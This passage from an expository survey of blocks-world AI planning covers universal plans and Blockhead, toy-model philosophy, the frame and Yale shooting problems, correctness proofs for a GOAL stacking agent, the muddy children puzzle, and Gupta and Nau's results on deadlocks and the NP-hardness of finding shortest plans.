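Blockhead does not contradict Ginsberg's theorem, because the theorem is about arbitrary functions and stacking blocks to match a model is a highly regular one. The program challenged the premise that an agent that does not plan needs an enormous circuit for a task with an enormous number of situations, which is false for the fruitcake problem.

Blockhead is not a universal plan by Ginsberg's definition either. It stores the locations where it has put its markers, so the same reading from its visual system can lead to different actions at different times. A universal plan has no memory and responds only to the current situation. Somebody defending Ginsberg could therefore say that Blockhead solved the problem by using memory, which a universal plan is not allowed to have.

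This defence does not save the example, because a short rule without any memory also works. If some clear block is on another block and is out of place, put it on the table; otherwise, add the next letter to the tower. A block is out of place if it, or anything underneath it, is not where the goal requires. The rule gives an action for each of the 4,596,553 arrangements, moves no block more than twice, and always produces the word. Ginsberg might answer that checking everything underneath a block already takes a little thinking. But the circuits in his proof are allowed to do this checking, and they would not need to be large for this task.

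Chapman had objected that Nilsson's sensors solved most of the problem, but the same objection could be raised against Blockhead, whose circuit can have a marker placed on a block with a particular letter. He had a better reply on this point. He maintained that his marker operations were general-purpose and, except for the handling of letters, consistent with evidence about human vision. This makes them less suspicious than a sensor for how much of "fruitcake" is finished. But his visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation and never processed an image, so the program could not show that real vision would supply the same information with as little computation.

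Ginsberg could also argue that Blockhead didn't address his other examples. Chapman wrote it in a day and described it as a trivial system for a trivial problem. It gives no reason to think that 152 gates would be enough to play chess or deal with a determined baby. Chapman acknowledged that even Pengi was limited to its own domain, did not improve with practice and couldn't detect some kinds of novelty. He agreed that many tasks require people to make and use plans, though he didn't think existing planners were a good account of how they do it.

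Schoppers defended universal plans differently in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), presenting them as a store of ready-made reactions that uses more memory to save time. He rejected both storing everything and working everything out afresh, but favoured storing more than Ginsberg did. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) begins from a point of agreement. It distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from those that mainly store the results of earlier planning and cover only some situations. Much of the disagreement with Schoppers was therefore about how much an agent should store.

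Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, judged that the exchange had not settled the question rigorously. They asked whether a universal plan could be both small and fast, meaning that its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They proved that for some families of planning tasks, no such plan can guarantee even to reach the goal eventually. The proof assumes the widely believed conjecture that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse. They also report Bart Selman's result that, under a similar assumption, some blocks-world goals have no small, fast universal plan that always follows a shortest route. These results give some support to Ginsberg's general pessimism, although the fruitcake example was badly chosen.

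Giving up either requirement, small size or speed, makes the problem easy. A suitably organised table is fast to consult but gigantic. A planner that replans from scratch after every action and uses only the first step of each plan is small but may be slow. Ginsberg could fairly say that such a planner thinks before acting.

If an agent carries out only the first step of each plan and then plans again, its planner has to find shortest plans. Jonsson and Bäckström show why with a toy world even smaller than the blocks world. It contains two facts, p and q, and the goal is to make p true, which takes one action. Other actions make q true or false. When q is true, a careless planner proposes to make it false and then to make p true. When q is false, it proposes to make it true and then to make p true. Both plans are valid, but the agent will switch q back and forth forever. The example shows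 that a universal plan is complete only if the agent arrives at the goal, and that having a valid plan at every moment is not enough.

### Philosophers on toy models

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden asks how very unrealistic models can teach us about real economies. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a board and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Sharply divided districts formed even when the rule allowed counters to stay in mixed neighbourhoods. Sugden thinks of such a model as an imaginary world, not as a real city with details removed. In his view, we reason from it to real cities by induction, much as we might reason from some real cities to others. The inference is stronger when the imaginary world is credible, meaning that it could be real given what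 we know about how things work.

Sugden's account doesn't apply to every use of a toy example. The Sussman anomaly doesn't have to be credible, because the argument against the older planners is deductive. Credibility matters when someone wants to carry a mechanism or possibility over to another setting. When Ginsberg asks about the baby, for instance, he is questioning whether Schoppers's story is a credible picture of a household.

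The main objection to Sugden is that credibility may be only a feeling. A familiar or well-told story can seem credible without being good evidence, and an absurd model, like the frictionless machine in Minsky and Papert's story about the physicist, can be very informative. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, had a similar worry about planning research, that "anybody can concoct convenient toy 'problems' that sound like bits of human activity". He wanted researchers to state their view of human activity as a whole before they chose their examples. He thought everyday life was mostly routine. If so, a series of new blocks puzzles is a poor sample of it. The complaint also applies to Chapman's Blockhead, although Chapman was Agre's collaborator.

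In *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann distinguish embedded toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed theory, from autonomous ones, which do not. A model of a frictionless machine is embedded in mechanics, which explains where leaving out friction will cause errors. Under suitable conditions, an embedded model can provide a how-actually explanation, an account of why something really happens. Schelling's model of segregation is autonomous. It is often best understood as a how-possibly explanation, which describes one way segregation could come about without establishing that any real city became segregated that way.

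As a model of how people or robots act, the blocks world looks autonomous, because STRIPS is a notation with theorems about it and not a well-confirmed theory of behaviour. John McCarthy's note *Problems with the Blocks World* starts with a robot that joins a group of people to build a house and shares the investment, the work and the proceeds. The note then simplifies the task step by step until it reaches the kind of problem that programs had solved. A reader can see what each step removes, but there is no theory comparable to mechanics for predicting which of the removed details will matter when somebody tries to put them back.

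Blockhead is therefore a how-possibly explanation, showing how a person might stack blocks without a plan. Chapman tried to embed one part of it in an established theory by citing evidence about human vision. Finding out whether people work like this would require studying people, and Chapman called for careful research on how they use plans.

One objection to Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann is that many models are only partly embedded, so the distinction may not settle what a particular model explains. Another is that how-possibly explanations are easy to produce. A classical planner can also spell "fruitcake", and so can the short rule without memory, so success at the task is no evidence for one mechanism over another. A how-possibly explanation is most valuable when someone has seriously doubted that the thing could be done. Ginsberg had doubted that an agent could solve the fruitcake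 problem without planning unless it had unusually helpful sensors, which is why a program written in a day was worth publishing.

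## How are claims about agents proved in the blocks world?

A proof about an agent needs an exact account of what its actions do and how it chooses among them. Researchers took years to get both right even for a few blocks, and they found some of the best-known mistakes with examples as small as the Sussman anomaly.

### A block move in logic

The situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced in 1963, describes actions in ordinary logic. In the version that Ray Reiter published in 1991, a situation is a history of the actions so far. S0 is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation after the agent does action a in s. A fact that can change takes the situation as its last argument, so on(A, B, S0) means that A is on B at the start.

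STRIPS lists the effects of each action, but as a procedure for updating a set of facts rather than as premises for a proof. It is also less expressive than the situation calculus. Rosenschein (1982), in *Research on Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, points out that STRIPS cannot describe an action with an uncertain outcome. In the situation calculus, one can write that a dropped block lands either on the table or on C.

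Take the elementary blocks world, where move(x, y) transfers block x to y, and y is either another block or the table. The move is possible if x and y are both clear, and the table always counts as clear. It has two effects:

- on(x, y, do(move(x, y), s))
- if on(x, z, s) and z ≠ y, then not on(x, z, do(move(x, y), s))

Start with A on B, and with B and C on the table, and let S1 be do(move(A, C), S0). It follows from the two effects that in S1 A is on C and no longer on B. Nothing follows about B. As far as these premises go, B might have left the table and settled on top of A. To exclude this, we have to add that moving one block leaves the others where they are:

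- if on(u, v, s) and u ≠ x, then on(u, v, do(move(x, y), s))

A frame axiom is a statement that an action does not change something. If the blocks have colours, we need a frame axiom stating that moving a block does not change any colours. If the agent also has a paintbrush, we need another stating that painting does not move any blocks. With 10 kinds of action and 20 kinds of changeable fact, there are 200 pairs, and most need a frame axiom because most actions do not change most facts. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

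Reiter's solution was to write one axiom for each kind of fact, covering everything that can make it true or false. He called it a successor state axiom. For "on", if action a is possible in s, the axiom is:

on(x, y, do(a, s)) ↔ a = move(x, y) ∨ [on(x, y, s) ∧ ¬∃z a = move(x, z)]

In words, x is on y after the action exactly when the action put it there, or when it was there already and the action did not move it. B was on the table before move(A, C), and that action does not move B, so B is still on the table in S1. The only other premise we need is that A and B are different blocks. Painting requires no extra axiom about "on", since painting a block does not move anything.

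Reiter's version also includes a principle of induction. If a property holds in S0 and every possible action preserves it, the property holds in every situation the agent can reach. Suppose, for example, that each block starts on exactly one thing, and the agent performs move(x, y). By the axiom, x is then on y and nothing else, and the other blocks stay where they were, so each block is still on exactly one thing. This argument covers any number of blocks and sequences of moves of any length.

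A successor state axiom is correct only if its author has thought of every way in which the fact can change. This is easy when moving a block is the only action. If a baby can also disturb the blocks, as in Schoppers's example, the author has to rewrite the axiom.

### The Yale shooting problem

In the 1980s many logicians hoped to avoid both the long list of frame axioms and having to think of every cause of change. They wanted a single default rule that every fact stays as it is unless there is a reason to think otherwise. To apply the rule, one counts each change as an exception and assumes no more exceptions than the known facts require.

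Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, of Yale University, tested this idea in 1986 with a story of three actions. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a man named Fred, who is alive at the start. Two premises describe the actions. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Waiting has no stated effects. Everybody who hears the story concludes that Fred dies, but the default rule also permits a different ending:

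| After this action | Expected story | Rival story |
|---|---|---|
| load | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun loaded, Fred alive |
| wait | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun unloaded (exception), Fred alive |
| shoot | Fred dead (exception) | Fred alive |

In the rival story, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot does not harm Fred. Apart from the change that loading causes, each story contains one exception to the default rule, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the expected story. We can conclude only that either Fred died or the gun became unloaded.

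The example refutes the claim that minimising change is enough to capture how things persist. Nothing in the story suggests that the gun was unloaded, even though real guns sometimes are while nobody is looking. A logic that allows this unloading would let other facts stop being true in the same way whenever that avoided a later exception.

An early repair was to prefer the sequence of events in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer about Fred, because his death comes later than the gun's unloading would have. The repair fails on another toy story, usually credited to Henry Kautz. A man leaves his car in a car park, and two nights later it is gone. The rule implies that the car vanished just before he returned, but there is no reason to think so.

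Successor state axioms give the right answer in Fred's case. The gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action was loading it, or when it was loaded before and the action was not unloading it. Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so it stays loaded and Fred dies. But this works because whoever wrote the axiom had already decided which actions can unload a gun, and the default rule was meant to make that decision unnecessary.

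Default rules are still used, in more careful forms. A logic program for the blocks world posted online as *block asp* has one persistence rule, under which a block stays where it is unless the program can derive that it is not there. In Fred's case, a program of this type would need a rule to derive that the gun was unloaded, and there is no such rule for waiting. Hanks and McDermott's premises also allowed reasoning backwards, from Fred's survival to an unloaded gun, which is how the rival story arose.

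### Keeping a goal

The axioms so far concern the world, and a proof about an agent also needs premises about what it wants and when it gives up. The standard account comes from *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. An agent has what they call a persistent goal that p if:

1. it wants p to be true at some later time;
2. it believes that p is not true now;
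3. it will keep the goal at least until it believes that p is true or believes that p will never be true.

The third condition depends on what the agent believes, not on the facts. An agent with an impossible goal can keep it forever and still meet the condition if it never works out that the goal is impossible.

Cohen and Levesque proved that, under certain conditions, an agent's persistent goal p comes true. They assume that no agent keeps such a goal forever. By definition, the agent will drop the goal only after it believes that p is true or impossible. If it never believes that p is impossible before dropping the goal, then at some point it believes that p is true. If its beliefs about p are always correct when it holds them, p is true at that point.

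The proof is valid, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the agent eventually drops the goal. An agent that wants B on C but never acts satisfies all three conditions of the definition. To prove that an agent will build the tower, we also need to know how it chooses its moves.

### A program that stacks blocks

GOAL is a programming language in which the programmer writes an agent's beliefs and goals as logical statements and adds rules for choosing actions. A "belief" here is a fact that is stored in the program's description of the current state or follows from it. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues present the language and a logic for proving properties of its programs. They call an agent correct when its program realises the goals it starts with, and they prove this for an agent that buys two books on the web.

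Hindriks (2009), in *Programming Rational Agents in GOAL*, introduces the language with an agent for the elementary blocks world. The example has seven blocks. The towers below run from top to bottom:

| | Towers |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about the start | A on B on C; D on E; F on G |
| Goal | A on E on B; F on D on C; G by itself |

A block is misplaced if it, or anything under it, is not where the goal requires, as in the short rule for spelling "fruitcake". Otherwise it is in position. At the start, only C and G are in position. For instance, B is on C but belongs on the table, and E is on the table but belongs on B.

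The agent has two rules for choosing actions, which we can call the building rule and the clearing rule:

- Building rule: if X is misplaced and belongs on Y, and Y is in position, move X onto Y.
- Clearing rule: if X is misplaced, move X to the table.

In both cases the block and its destination must be clear. When the rules permit several moves, the agent picks any of them, so two runs on the same task can differ. Hindriks gives one run that first unstacks everything and takes eight moves, and three runs that take six. Six is the minimum because five blocks are misplaced and must each move at least once, and A must move twice. A is above B both at the start and in the goal, but it must come off so that B can move. Hindriks, Jonker and Pasman call such a block a self-deadlock in *Exploring Heuristic Action Selection in Agent Programming*.

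A GOAL agent drops a goal only when it has completely achieved it, which agent researchers call blind commitment. Cohen and Levesque's rule is less strict because it also allows an agent to give up a goal it believes is impossible. Some goals are impossible on a table with places for only two stacks, for example, and a GOAL agent could keep such a goal forever. Experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents give up impossible goals.

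The programmer also has to enter the goal as a single statement. If "A on B" and "B on C" are separate goals, the agent may put A on B and delete that goal as achieved. It may then take A off, put B on C and delete the other goal. The agent has then achieved each goal at some point, but there is no tower. Hindriks notes the connection with the Sussman anomaly.

### Why the agent reaches its goal

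The proof uses an invariant and a quantity that keeps decreasing. The invariant is that once a block is in position, it stays in position. The agent never moves such a block, because both rules apply only to misplaced blocks. Moving a misplaced block does not change whether any other block is in position, because that depends only on what is underneath a block, and the block that moves has nothing on top of it.

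Hindriks and colleagues call a move constructive if it puts a block in position. Each constructive move reduces the number of misplaced blocks by one. But some of the agent's moves are not constructive, such as putting A on the table at the start. To cover these, we can also count the misplaced blocks that are on top of another block. Call the number of misplaced blocks M, and the number of these that are not on the table K. Here are the two counts in one of the six-move runs:

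| Move | M | K | M + K |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| A to the table | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| B to the table | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| D onto C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| F onto D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| E onto B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A onto E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A constructive move always lowers M and never raises K. A move that takes a misplaced block off another block and leaves it on the table, still misplaced, lowers K and does not change M. Both kinds of move therefore lower M + K. This sum is at most 2n at the start, where n is the number of blocks, so the agent makes at most 2n moves.

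We still have to show that the agent does not get stuck before the sum reaches zero. If a misplaced block is on another block, the top block of its stack is misplaced too, because it is either that block or somewhere above it. The top block is also clear, so the agent can put it on the table.

If all the misplaced blocks are on the table, choose one that belongs as low as possible in its goal tower and call it X. X does not belong on the table, because then it would already be in position. It belongs on some block Y, which must be in position, because otherwise Y would have been a lower choice than X. Nothing is on X, since a block on top of it would be misplaced and not on the table. Nothing is on Y either, because any block there would have to be in position, and only X belongs on Y. The building rule therefore lets the agent put X on Y. So the agent always has a move until every block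 is in position, and it reaches its goal.

One mistake in the program lets the agent pick up a misplaced block from the table and put it down elsewhere on the table. This changes neither M nor K, so an agent that picks any permitted move could move E around the table forever. The proof works if move(X, Y) also requires that X is not already on Y. Another remedy is to assume that the choice is fair, meaning that the agent does not pass over a move forever while that move remains available. Hindriks noticed the problematic move and suggested requiring X and Y to be different, but this doesn't rule it out, because a block and the table are already different.

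Checking every case by computer is an alternative to a proof of this kind. Three blocks give 13 possible starts and 13 complete goals, or 169 tasks, while ten blocks give about 3.5 quadrillion tasks. The proof covers all of them, as well as tasks with a hundred blocks. Even so, Jensen's *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* cites a review which found that model checking, the automatic exploration of a system's possible states, remains the main practical tool for verifying multi-agent systems.

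### From an argument to a formal proof

The argument above is in English. A formal proof breaks it into small steps that a program could check. Jensen uses statements of the form {φ} a {ψ}, known as Hoare triples, which mean that if φ is true before action a, then ψ is true after it. From these he builds statements of the form "φ ensures ψ", meaning that once φ holds, it continues to hold until ψ becomes true, and ψ does become true. To prove one, he has to show that:

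- no action of the agent makes φ false without making ψ true;
- at least one action makes ψ true.

For the stacking agent, φ could describe one arrangement of the blocks and ψ could be "M + K is smaller than it was". Every permitted move makes ψ true, and there is always a permitted move. Chaining these steps together shows that the agent reaches the goal from any starting arrangement. The frame problem returns here because the proof also needs frame axioms for everything that each action leaves unchanged.

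Jensen's own example is an agent that has to collect one red block in Blocks World for Teams, a simulation in which agents fetch coloured blocks from rooms. The appendix to his paper begins with the step in which the agent moves from its starting place to the room with the block. Normally, an agent in the simulation learns where the blocks are only by entering the rooms. Jensen's logic had no good way to represent perception, so he wrote the block's location into the agent's initial beliefs. His theorem is therefore about an agent that does not need to search. He also translated the program into logic partly by hand, so a reader has to trust the translation as well as the proof.

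### What the proof assumes

Jensen says his method needs the first four assumptions in the table below. The stacking agent needs the others too.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent moves blocks | blocks in position stay there | a baby knocks over a finished tower |
| Each move has its stated effect | M + K falls with every move | the hand drops a block |
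| The agent's initial beliefs are complete and correct | the agent's idea of "misplaced" matches the table | the agent believes that it has finished and stops |
| Moves take no time | each choice is about a settled table | a block is in the air when the agent makes its next choice |
| The table has room for every block | a misplaced block can always go to the table | the agent has nowhere to put a block |
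| The goal is possible and gives every block a place | every block is either in position or misplaced | a block outside the goal gets in the way |
| The agent keeps the whole goal until the end | both rules refer to the same goal throughout | the agent takes apart what it has built |
| No moves from table to table, or a fair choice | every run makes progress | the agent shuffles one block forever |

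Without the assumption about the goal, the agent can get stuck. Suppose that A is on B and the goal is only to have B on C and C on the table. The goal doesn't specify a position for A, so A is not misplaced and the clearing rule does not apply to it. B is misplaced, but the agent can't move it because A is on top, so the agent has no permitted move. This is the first task in this account of the blocks world, and a planner solves it in four actions. For such cases, Hindriks gives a different clearing rule that removes any block the agent has no goal to keep where it is.

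Some of the assumptions are stronger than necessary. Hindriks remarks that the agent would still do well if others interfered, provided it could perceive what had happened, and the proof can be adapted to show this. The rules depend only on the current arrangement and the goal, so if the interference eventually stops and the agent's beliefs are correct at that moment, the agent needs at most 2n more moves. There is no such guarantee if the interference never stops.

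A proof like this shows that its conclusion holds if its assumptions do. Anyone applying the theorem to a warehouse robot has to check each row of the table against the warehouse, and the theorem doesn't help with that. The same is true of proofs about whether an agent will accept being shut down.

### Worlds that contain minds

The stacking agent has beliefs about blocks, but nothing on the table has beliefs of its own. Much of what people want to prove about agents involves other agents. Rosenschein gives the example of a person who says the room is cold to get someone else to turn up the heating. To plan such a remark, the speaker needs to predict how it will change the listener's beliefs and what the listener will then do.

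*Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord et al., 2017) argues that the blocks world is deficient for this purpose. Its objects are inanimate, so extensional logic is enough to describe them. In an extensional logic, two names for the same thing are always interchangeable, so if A is the top block and the top block is clear, then A is clear.

This reasoning fails for knowledge. Suppose Ann knows that the top block is clear, because top blocks always are, but she hasn't seen which block it is. The top block is A. If "knows" is treated as an ordinary relation in first-order logic, replacing "the top block" with "A" gives the false conclusion that Ann knows that A is clear. Peveler and colleagues make the same point with a person who knows that a team's manager is its most responsible member but doesn't know that the manager is Moe. They conclude that researchers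 need a logic with special operators for knowledge and belief, and test worlds in which some objects are agents with minds. They call these worlds cognitive microworlds.

One example has two people in a room with three blocks on a table. The first person puts A on B, the second leaves the room, and the first then moves A to the table. A program that oversees the room correctly concludes that the first person believes A is on the table and the second believes it is still on B. Later the first person also changes the goal from putting C on B to putting A on C. When the second returns and starts moving blocks toward the old goal, the program tells him about the change, after about three-quarters of a second on average.

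The demonstration shows that the logic can represent a false belief and reason from it. But the program's axioms guarantee that it perceives everything that happens in the room, and that everybody knows this. It does not have to infer what people believe from the way they talk or behave, which is the difficult part outside a microworld.

The case for special operators is also weaker than the case for including minds. Rosenschein's report describes an alternative by his colleague Kurt Konolige that stays within first-order logic and treats a belief as a sentence. "The top block is clear" and "A is clear" are different sentences, even if they are about the same block, so one cannot simply replace the other. Rosenschein adds that the usual operators imply that an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, which no real agent could do. Peveler and colleagues maintain that first-order methods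 lead to false conclusions even in more sophisticated versions. Both approaches still require the world to contain something that has beliefs.

### Two muddy children

The muddy children puzzle is a standard example of how much can depend on what one agent knows about another. Ann and Ben both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks whether either of them knows if their own forehead is muddy, and they answer at the same time. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes.

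There are four possibilities to begin with, and the children can eliminate them as follows:

| Ann | Ben | After the father's statement | After both children answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | muddy | possible | possible |
| muddy | clean | possible | impossible: Ann would have seen no mud and said yes |
| clean | muddy | possible | impossible: Ben would have seen no mud and said yes |
| clean | clean | impossible | impossible |

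Ann sees that Ben is muddy but doesn't know whether she is muddy too. If she were clean, Ben would have seen no mud on her, concluded from their father's statement that he was muddy, and answered yes. He answered no, so she must be muddy. Ben reasons the same way about her.

Each child could already see that somebody was muddy, but Ann did not know that Ben knew it. As far as she could tell, she might be clean, and then Ben would have seen a clean forehead and not known whether there was any mud. The father's statement removes this doubt because each child hears it and knows that the other has heard it too. If he had whispered the same words to each child in secret, neither could have learned anything from the other's "no", and both would have kept saying no.

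This proof also assumes that the children are truthful and reason perfectly, and that each knows this about the other. If Ann thinks that Ben may not have been listening, she learns nothing about her own forehead from his first answer.

The only physical facts in the puzzle are whether Ann is muddy and whether Ben is muddy. Neither changes, so a STRIPS description that contains only these two facts stays the same throughout. The father's statement adds and removes no facts in this description, although it is the reason the children can answer yes.

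## How hard is the blocks world?

Reaching a goal in the elementary blocks world is easy, even for a program that chooses its moves less carefully than the stacking agent. The program can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks, which takes at most 2m moves for m blocks. Gupta and Nau show that a program can produce this plan in time proportional to the size of the task.

The table method can produce a plan much longer than necessary. Suppose nine of ten blocks already form the goal tower and the tenth, which belongs on top, is on the table. One move would complete the tower, but the table method uses 17: eight to take the blocks down and nine to build the tower. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) credits Bart Selman with the result that putting all the blocks on the table and restacking them takes at most twice the minimum number of steps.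 The example above shows that this is true only if the program leaves alone every block that is already in position.

Hill climbing also produces plans without search. The programmer gives each arrangement a number, and the program always makes a move that lowers the number. This fails if the program reaches an arrangement, other than the goal, from which no move lowers the number. That cannot happen with the sum M + K from the proof about the stacking agent.

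Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, had a language model write numbering functions for ten planning domains, including the blocks world. Whenever a checking program found a state where hill climbing would get stuck, it returned that state to the model, which wrote a new function. The model needed 3.4 attempts per domain on average, and the finished functions worked on nearly all the test tasks, most of which were much larger than the training tasks. Pereira and colleagues accepted plans of any length, so their results don't cover the separate problem of finding a shortest plan.

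### Deadlocks

Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Each block is where the other has to go, so one of them has to be moved to the table first. The shortest plan therefore has three moves, even though only two blocks are misplaced.

Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. In their definition, a set of blocks b1, …, bp is deadlocked if there are blocks d1, …, dp such that:

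1. in the current arrangement, each block bi is somewhere above di;
2. in the goal, b1 is somewhere above d2, b2 is somewhere above d3, and so on, with bp somewhere above d1;
3. none of the blocks b1, …, bp is in position.

In the example, b1 is A, b2 is B, d1 is C and d2 is D. A deadlocked set can also consist of a single block, as in the self-deadlock that forced the stacking agent to move A twice.

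Gupta and Nau's planning algorithm is a form of hill climbing. It first checks that the goal is consistent and mentions only blocks that exist. Then it repeats these steps:

1. If the arrangement meets the goal, stop.
2. If some clear block can go straight to its final position, make that constructive move.
3. If there is no constructive move, choose any clear, misplaced block and put it on the table. We can call this a detour, because the block will have to move again.

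The stacking agent in GOAL could put a misplaced block on the table at any time. Gupta and Nau's algorithm does so only when it has no constructive move, and at that point every clear, misplaced block belongs to a deadlocked set. There must be a deadlock because something is in the way of each of these blocks, and on top of that obstruction there is always another clear, misplaced block, which is obstructed in the same way. Since the number of blocks is finite, following this chain eventually leads back to a block already visited, and the blocks in that loop are deadlocked.

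Two tasks with three blocks show how the algorithm works. The first is the Sussman anomaly, which planners failed on if they had to finish one subgoal before starting another. The second starts with A on B, B on C and C on the table, and its goal is to have A on B and B on the table.

| | Sussman anomaly | A on B on C, with B to go on the table |
|---|---|---|
| In position at the start | nothing | C |
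| Move 1 | C to the table (constructive) | A to the table (detour) |
| Move 2 | B onto C (constructive) | B to the table (constructive) |
| Move 3 | A onto B (constructive) | A onto B (constructive) |

The anomaly contains no deadlock. A and B have no blocks underneath them at the start, and C has none underneath it in the goal, so none of the three can be part of a deadlock. The algorithm never has to make a detour, and it finds the shortest plan.

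In the other task only A and B are misplaced, but the plan needs three moves because A is above B both at the start and in the goal. A has to come off so that B can reach the table, and then go back on.

### The length of a shortest plan

Let m be the number of blocks and q the number in position at the start. Each of the other m − q blocks has to move at least once. Gupta and Nau prove that the length of a shortest plan is

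m − q + t

where t is the smallest number of detours that the algorithm can make, if it chooses the best block each time it has to make one. For the anomaly this gives 3 − 0 + 0 = 3, and for the other task 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. The stacking agent's task had seven blocks, two of them in position, and needed one detour, which gives the six moves found earlier.

The proof starts from any plan and improves it without making it longer. Moves of blocks that were already in position can be removed. If a block moves three times or more, two moves are enough, the first to the table and the last to its destination. If a block can go straight to its final position, moving it there immediately doesn't lengthen the plan, because neither it nor anything underneath it will have to move again. Some shortest plan therefore has the same form as the algorithm's plans, with detours only when there is no constructive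 move.

The formula also limits how long a plan can be when an algorithm chooses its detours arbitrarily. After a detour, a block's next move takes it to its final position, so no block makes more than one detour. The plan therefore has at most 2(m − q) moves. Since every plan has at least m − q moves, this one is at most twice as long as the shortest. If there are no deadlocks, the plan is the shortest possible.

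### Choosing which deadlock to break

One deadlock by itself is not a problem, because putting any of its clear blocks on the table breaks it. The trouble comes when several deadlocks overlap. Gupta and Nau give an example with thirteen blocks, with the towers here running from top to bottom:

| | Towers |
|---|---|
| Start | A on B on C; D on E on F; G on H on I; J on K on L on M |
| Goal | J on C on F on I; A on K on B; D on L on E; G on M on H |

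Only block I is in position, and the algorithm has no constructive move, so it has to put A, D, G or J on the table. The six deadlocked sets are A alone, D alone, G alone, and J paired with each of A, D and G. Moving J breaks three deadlocks, while moving any of the others breaks only two, so J looks like the best choice.

Putting J on the table is a mistake. A, D and G are each deadlocked on their own, so each needs a detour whatever happens to J. Those three detours also break every deadlock involving J, so J can then go straight to its place on C. The best plan has 12 + 3 = 15 moves, and every plan that puts J on the table has at least 16.

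With thirteen blocks, a person can see this after a little thought, but Gupta and Nau prove that in general the choice is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Is there a plan of at most L moves?" is in NP because the evidence is a plan. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would lead to fast methods for everything in NP, where "fast" again means within some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

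The proof translates the feedback arc set problem, which was already known to be NP-hard, into blocks. In that problem, we have a diagram of points joined by arrows and want to know whether deleting at most k arrows would leave no circular routes. Gupta and Nau turn each point into a stack, with "out" blocks above "in" blocks. For each arrow from v to w, one of v's out blocks must end up on one of w's in blocks. All the other blocks must end up on the table.

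An out block of v can't go to its place on w's in block until all the out blocks have left w's stack. If there is also an arrow from w back to v, neither stack can be cleared first. Every circular route in the diagram becomes a deadlock in this way. Putting an out block on the table breaks all the deadlocks it belongs to, just as deleting an arrow breaks all the circular routes through it. The smallest number of detours is therefore the smallest number of arrows we must delete to break every circular route.

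A diagram with p points becomes a task with 2p² + 3p blocks, of which 2p² + 2p are misplaced. There is a plan of at most 2p² + 2p + k moves exactly when deleting k arrows is enough to remove every cycle. For two points with an arrow each way, this gives 14 blocks, 12 of them misplaced, and a shortest plan of 13 moves. A hundred points become 20,300 blocks, which is still a manageable translation. A fast method for finding shortest plans would therefore also give a fast way to solve the feedback arc set problem.

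Specifying the goal completely makes no difference to how hard it is to find a shortest plan. Gupta and Nau had asked several prominent planning researchers about this case, and some thought it was obviously easy while others thought it was obviously difficult. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the blocks world was the standard example in their field.

Other versions of the blocks world are at least as hard. If the table has room for only a limited number of blocks, finding a shortest plan remains NP-hard, though finding some plan is still easy. If the blocks also differ in size, even the shortest plan can be very long. The Towers of Hanoi with p discs, for example, takes at least 2^p − 1 moves, which is more than a million for twenty discs.

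### An unexpected source of difficulty

Planning researchers had used the blocks world mainly to study subgoals that undo each other. Gupta and Nau proved that such subgoals alone do not make shortest plans hard to find. When a task has no deadlocks, the hill-climbing algorithm finds a shortest plan in time that grows at most as the cube of the task's size, even if its subgoals interfere.

Interfering subgoals and deadlocks can occur separately. The Sussman anomaly has interfering subgoals but no deadlock. The task in which A and B have to exchange places has a deadlock, but achieving one subgoal doesn't undo the other. If the planner starts with "A on D", it puts B on the table and A on D, and can then put B on C. Starting with "B on C" works just as well.

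Gupta and Nau's explanation of the difficulty also applies outside the blocks world. An action taken for one goal sometimes makes another goal easier. In one of their examples, John lives two miles from a bakery and two miles from a dairy, and the shops are one mile apart, so going for bread takes him closer to the milk. With two shops the choice is simple, but when two possible actions help with different sets of later goals, it may be hard to tell which is better, as when choosing a detour in the blocks world.

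The result doesn't show that undoing is harmless in planning generally. Asai cites a proof by Bäckström and Nebel that planning is PSPACE-complete when actions can delete facts, but NP-complete when they can't. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as any in NP, and probably harder. Even in the blocks world, Gupta and Nau left open whether interfering subgoals cause difficulty when the table is small or when several blocks have the same name.

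### Drawing a fair sample of tasks

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Gupta and Nau's proof uses stacks designed to encode a diagram, and such stacks are unlikely to appear in ordinary tasks. Measuring how hard typical tasks are requires a sample, and it is easy to draw an unrepresentative one.

A natural way to generate a random arrangement is to shuffle the blocks and place them one at a time, with the table and the top of each existing stack equally likely. The results for three blocks are already lopsided:

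| Arrangement | Number of these | Share if all 13 are equally likely | Share from placing blocks one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three on the table | 1 | 7.7% | 16.7% |
| A stack of two and a single block | 6 | 46.2% | 58.3% |
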